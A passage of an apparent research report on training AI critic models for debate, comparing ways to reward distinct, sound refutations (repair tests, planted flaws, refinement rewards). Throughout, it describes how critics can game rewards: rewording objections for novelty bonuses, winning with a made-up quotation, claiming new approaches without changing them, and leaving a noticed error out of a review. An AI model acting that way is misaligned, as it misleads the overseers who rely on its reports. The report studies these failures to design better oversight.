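Some evidence supports human spot checks, mainly the 20-problem comparison by Hu and colleagues. Checks of that size can find common tricks but will usually miss rare ones. If 10% of the critiques that earn a novelty bonus are rewordings, a person who reads 20 of these critiques has an 88% chance of seeing at least one rewording, but if 1% are, the chance is 18%. Reading the critiques with the largest bonuses first would make sense, because they influence training the most. Two people will still sometimes disagree about whether an objection is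 new, as they did on a fifth of the solution pairs in mathematics.

A designer could also teach diversity by example instead of rewarding it. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on responses that solved each problem by three different approaches, and another on responses that presented a single approach in three formats. When asked for three solutions, the first copy got at least one right on 69.8% of OlympiadBench problems, compared with 65.8% for the second. On AIME, the first copy did slightly worse, at 56.7% compared with 58.3%.

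No judge evaluated the first copy's approaches, so presenting one approach as three gave it no advantage. But the researchers checked its behaviour by counting phrases such as "another approach", which a model can write without changing its approach. The benefit also depended on whether the model could already carry out the alternative approaches. Average accuracy rose by 11.7 points on problems where it could, and by an uncertain 3.5 points on 30 problems where it could not. The drug critic can already divide 10 by 50, so worked examples of varied critiques might help it.

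Like the measures discussed earlier, none of these methods can distinguish a sound objection from a false one that wins, and training would reinforce a winning false objection more strongly the rarer it was. If the arithmetic critique in the group of eight had won with a made-up quotation from the study, it would still have formed a cluster of one and received an advantage of 0.775, four times that of each critique that made the valid objection.

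## Checking a refutation by what it changes

A designer could look at what changes when somebody acts on a critique, instead of comparing critiques with one another. If the drug critic is right about the arithmetic, the 30% has to become 20%, however the critic words the point.

### The repair test

This report proposes grouping critiques by the correction that answers them, which nobody seems to have tried in debate training. Two critiques belong to the same refutation class if the same correction to the claim answers both. To check this, one model writes the smallest correction that would answer each critique, and another model checks whether that correction also answers the others.

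For the drug trial, the results would be:

| Correction | Five self-selection critiques | Arithmetic critique |
|---|---|---|
| Assign patients at random and find the same death rates | All answered | Still stands |
| Change "30%" to "20%" | All still stand | Answered |

The test correctly sorts the critiques into two classes, and a sixth wording of the self-selection objection would not add a third. A model needs only a hypothetical corrected version of the study to do this sorting, so the test works even though nobody can randomise a finished study.

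The closest published check seems to come from *Tampered ML*, in which Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of plans for machine-learning experiments. Each pair contains a plan based on a published paper and a copy with one methodological flaw added. They kept a pair only if the edit changed the experiment somebody would run, so that no single faithful implementation could satisfy both versions. The median edit changed 2% of a plan of about 1,050 words, so a word-level measure would treat most of these pairs as near-copies.

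### Where the repair test can fail

The correction has to be small because withdrawing the whole claim would answer every critique. Even a modest correction can be too broad. For example, "Fewer of the treated patients died" leaves out the causal claim and the percentage, so it answers both the self-selection and arithmetic objections. The test would then count the critic's only two refutations as one.

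One defect can also have several sound repairs. A researcher could address self-selection by randomising, comparing patients of similar health, or dropping the claim that the drug caused the difference. If a model chose a different repair for each wording of the same critique, comparing the text of the repairs would again count rewordings as new refutations. Checking whether each repair also resolves the other critiques mostly avoids this.

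Some pairs are still hard to classify, such as the earlier objections about self-selection and the patients' ages. Randomising resolves both, but adjusting for age may not resolve self-selection. A stricter rule would put two critiques in the same class only if the smallest repair for each also resolves the other. This rule separates the two objections, but it can produce inconsistent groups, where A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C.

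Finally, a verifier has to judge whether the corrected claim is better than the original. Otherwise, if a critic falsely says that the true cut was 25%, the test counts this false objection as a new class, because changing the figure to 25% answers that critique and no other.

Models are only fairly good at such comparisons. The strongest models Ebadian and colleagues tested chose the sounder plan in both presentation orders for about 78% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy. Models sometimes preferred the flawed plan because it was more specific or followed common practice. They did worse when they scored each plan alone, so a verifier should probably see the original and corrected claims side by side.

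Graduate-level reviewers rejected or questioned 44 of the 210 pairs, mostly ones that strong models had also failed. In most of these cases, they agreed that the edit changed the method but weren't convinced that it made the experiment clearly worse. This is mildly encouraging for the repair test, since sorting critiques only requires judging what changes, though deciding which critiques deserve a reward is harder.

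### Planting flaws and counting how many the critic finds

Planting flaws makes verification easier because the tester already knows what is wrong. The tester inserts errors into a claim and measures the critic's recall:

recall = planted flaws found / planted flaws

If a tester had planted both errors in the drug claim, the five self-selection critiques together would score 1/2, the same as any one of them alone. Adding the arithmetic critique would raise the score to 1.

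*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large experiment of this kind. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI then trained a model called CriticGPT on contractors' ratings of critiques, mostly critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Raters agreed more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about its other qualities, such as whether it contained nitpicks.

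Newer tests use whole research papers. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Each altered copy contained at most one error of each type. Reviewers also read a clean copy so that the researchers could count false alarms. Three language models judged whether each review mentioned the errors.

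One comparison closely resembles the drug critic's situation. The researchers ran the same coding agent, Claude Code, with two different prompts. These are its detection rates on the astrophysics papers:

| Prompt | Numerical errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence requesting a referee report | 42% | 29% |
| Detailed instructions for checking the paper | 91% | 61% |

The agent could run code with either prompt, but it wrote no multi-line scripts with the short prompt and 21 with the detailed one. The errors the researchers planted included miscalculated percentages. The agent could already check such numbers, and plain instructions were enough to make it do so. A designer might try similar instructions on the drug critic before adding any exploration bonus.

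Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Running the same model three times uncovered no additional errors, but pooling all the systems raised the total to 93. A second model may therefore find more new refutations than further samples from the first. However, Litvak did not vary the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are.

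Scoring a critic on recall alone can reward it for listing every objection it can generate. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors but made 512 comments, and Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were false. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also reported more that did not exist. A fair score therefore has to count false alarms. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, fewer than 10% of most systems' comments on clean papers were clearly wrong. For comments about mathematics, however, the leading systems' combined rate was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

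A critic can also score low despite having found the error. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system reported the planted error in 27% of 115 papers, but in some of the other papers it had recorded the error in its working notes and left it out of the review. A debate critic might likewise notice the arithmetic error and still choose the objection that usually wins.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

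McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than bugs people had already caught in ChatGPT's ordinary code. Before the team added a search step that made its critiques longer, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Training on planted flaws can therefore also narrow the range of flaws a critic reports. If testers plant many wrong percentages and few problems of study design, the drug critic might learn to check the arithmetic and stop mentioning self-selection.

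Some of CriticGPT's skill carried over from inserted bugs to naturally occurring ones. Contractors preferred its critiques to human critiques in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs, compared with over 80% on inserted bugs.

Realistic flaws are hard to make. Models found the flaws in Litvak's first set too easily, so later versions had text removed, such as the explanation of how a key measure was calculated. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions of this kind. The drug study's flaw is also something missing, randomisation, but it affects the whole design, and a tester could not plant it convincingly by deleting one sentence.

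Using language models to write the flaws, as Zubeldia and colleagues and Ebadian and colleagues did, may add a further bias. Models are unlikely to plant or find a kind of error they rarely come up with, so a critic could score highly without anyone noticing that it misses such errors.

Natural flaws can supplement planted ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured recall on 90 planted mistakes, then had people check the problems that its system reported in 60 published papers. In *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people first recorded the physical errors they saw in AI-generated videos, and the system found 228 of the 304. Scoring against human annotations avoids artificial errors but gives no credit for real flaws that the annotators missed, and a good critic should sometimes find those.

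### Rewarding critiques that improve the answer

A designer can also reward a critique when it leads to a better answer, without listing any flaws. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied this with mathematics problems whose answers they knew. One model solved a problem, a critic commented on the solution, and the first model revised it. Only the critic learned. They began with three rewards based on the answers alone:

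| Critic's reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the revised answer is correct | Too cautious: few wrong answers fixed |
| The same, minus 1 if the original answer was correct | Too cautious: few wrong answers fixed |
| 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one | Too aggressive: right answers spoiled |

With each reward, the critic became better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other kind, so none of the rewards taught it to tell the two apart.

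A short calculation, original to this report, helps explain the pattern. The critic cannot affect whether the original answer was correct, so subtracting 1 for a correct original does not change which critique is best, and the two cautious rewards are nearly the same. Suppose that asking for a change always fixes a wrong answer and always spoils a right one. The critic should then ask for a change when the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds one in two under the plain reward, or one in six under the reward of 1 and 0.2. In practice, fixing an answer is usually harder than spoiling one, which would make a critic under the plain reward even more cautious.

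Xi and colleagues did better by training the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded it for correctly judging the original answer. The second rewarded it when the revised answer was correct, and kept a smaller reward for correct verdicts. On a standard mathematics test, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.9% without a critic, 48.6% with the two-stage critic, and 46.1% with the best method that rewarded only the revision. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the revision-only method. Kenton and colleagues' debate critic also learned faster when its reward depended on its own verdict.

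A critic can also correctly judge a claim false without having a refutation. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a critic on examples with correct verdicts. It then judged 80.6% of solutions to AIME25 problems correctly, but its advice raised the solver's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through bad reasoning or gave vague advice.

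They then used reinforcement learning, first rewarding verdicts alone and later adding a refinement reward for the share of eight revised answers that were correct. Accuracy after revision reached 21.2%, compared with 19.6% when they continued to reward only verdicts. Most of the improvement therefore came from reinforcement learning on verdicts. With a stronger model, adding the refinement reward raised the AIME25 score by about one point but didn't improve scores on two other tests.

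A refinement reward gives a critic no reason to reword an objection and little reason to find a second one. If any self-selection critique leads to a better drug claim, all five wordings earn the full reward. "Check this again" can also earn it if the solver happens to succeed on the next attempt. One possible remedy is to combine this reward with the repair test and credit a group of critiques once for each distinct correction that improves the claim.

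For tasks with no known answer, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) bases the critic's reward on a judge model's comparison of each revised answer with the original. Training on this reward raised a small critic's score, roughly the percentage of revisions that GPT-4 preferred, from 70.8 to 81.1. But models that revised their own answers without a separate critic already scored 72.6. GPT-4 seems to prefer most revisions, so a high score is weak evidence that the critique exposed a real defect.

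### Costs, and judges who cannot check the claim

These tests cost more than counting words. The table estimates the work for eight critiques of one claim, using the numbers of revisions and comparisons from the two refinement studies:

| Test | Work per group | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repair test | 8 corrections, 56 checks | A broad correction merges different refutations |
| Planted flaws | 8 comparisons with a list of known flaws | The critic learns only the planted kinds |
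| Revision checked against a known answer | 64 revisions | A lucky second attempt earns the reward |
| Revision compared by a judge | 40 revisions, 80 comparisons | The judge prefers polish to correctness |

Planted flaws are cheap to score but can be expensive to prepare, especially if people write them.

Claims with a known flaw are also the best option when the judge cannot tell whether a claim is true. The tester knows the flaw, so the judge only has to recognise it in the critique. This works only on claims that somebody has prepared, so it can be used to train or audit a critic beforehand, but not to score a debate about a new claim.

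The repair test can still sort objections to a new claim. A judge who doesn't know whether the treated patients were healthier can see that randomising would answer all five self-selection critiques, but can't tell whether the objection they share is sound. Refinement rewards are less useful here, because one version needs the correct answer and the other repeats the judge's mistakes.

The judge's task is easier if it has to check only one specific objection. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system called OSVerify in which one component proposes errors in a mathematical solution and another checks whether each is real and serious. They deliberately used models too weak to solve many of the problems reliably. With at most 5% of valid solutions wrongly rejected, OSVerify caught 58% of invalid solutions to research-level problems,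 while repeated votes on whole solutions caught 36%. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers set the rejection thresholds on the test problems. Kenton and colleagues' judge also voted on whole answers, and it might do better if it voted on whether the critic's objection was real.

With stronger models, the system also worked on natural errors. Nie and colleagues used it to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and it found expert-confirmed mistakes in all of them, although the main results still held after correction.

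Narrowing the question does not help if the critic cannot find the error. When McAleese and colleagues had people choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to difficult programming problems, critiques from an early model did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation to spot bugs in solutions that had taken many attempts to produce. Other objections are easy to raise but impossible to check from the debate alone. Finding out whether healthier patients chose the drug, for example, requires their medical records.
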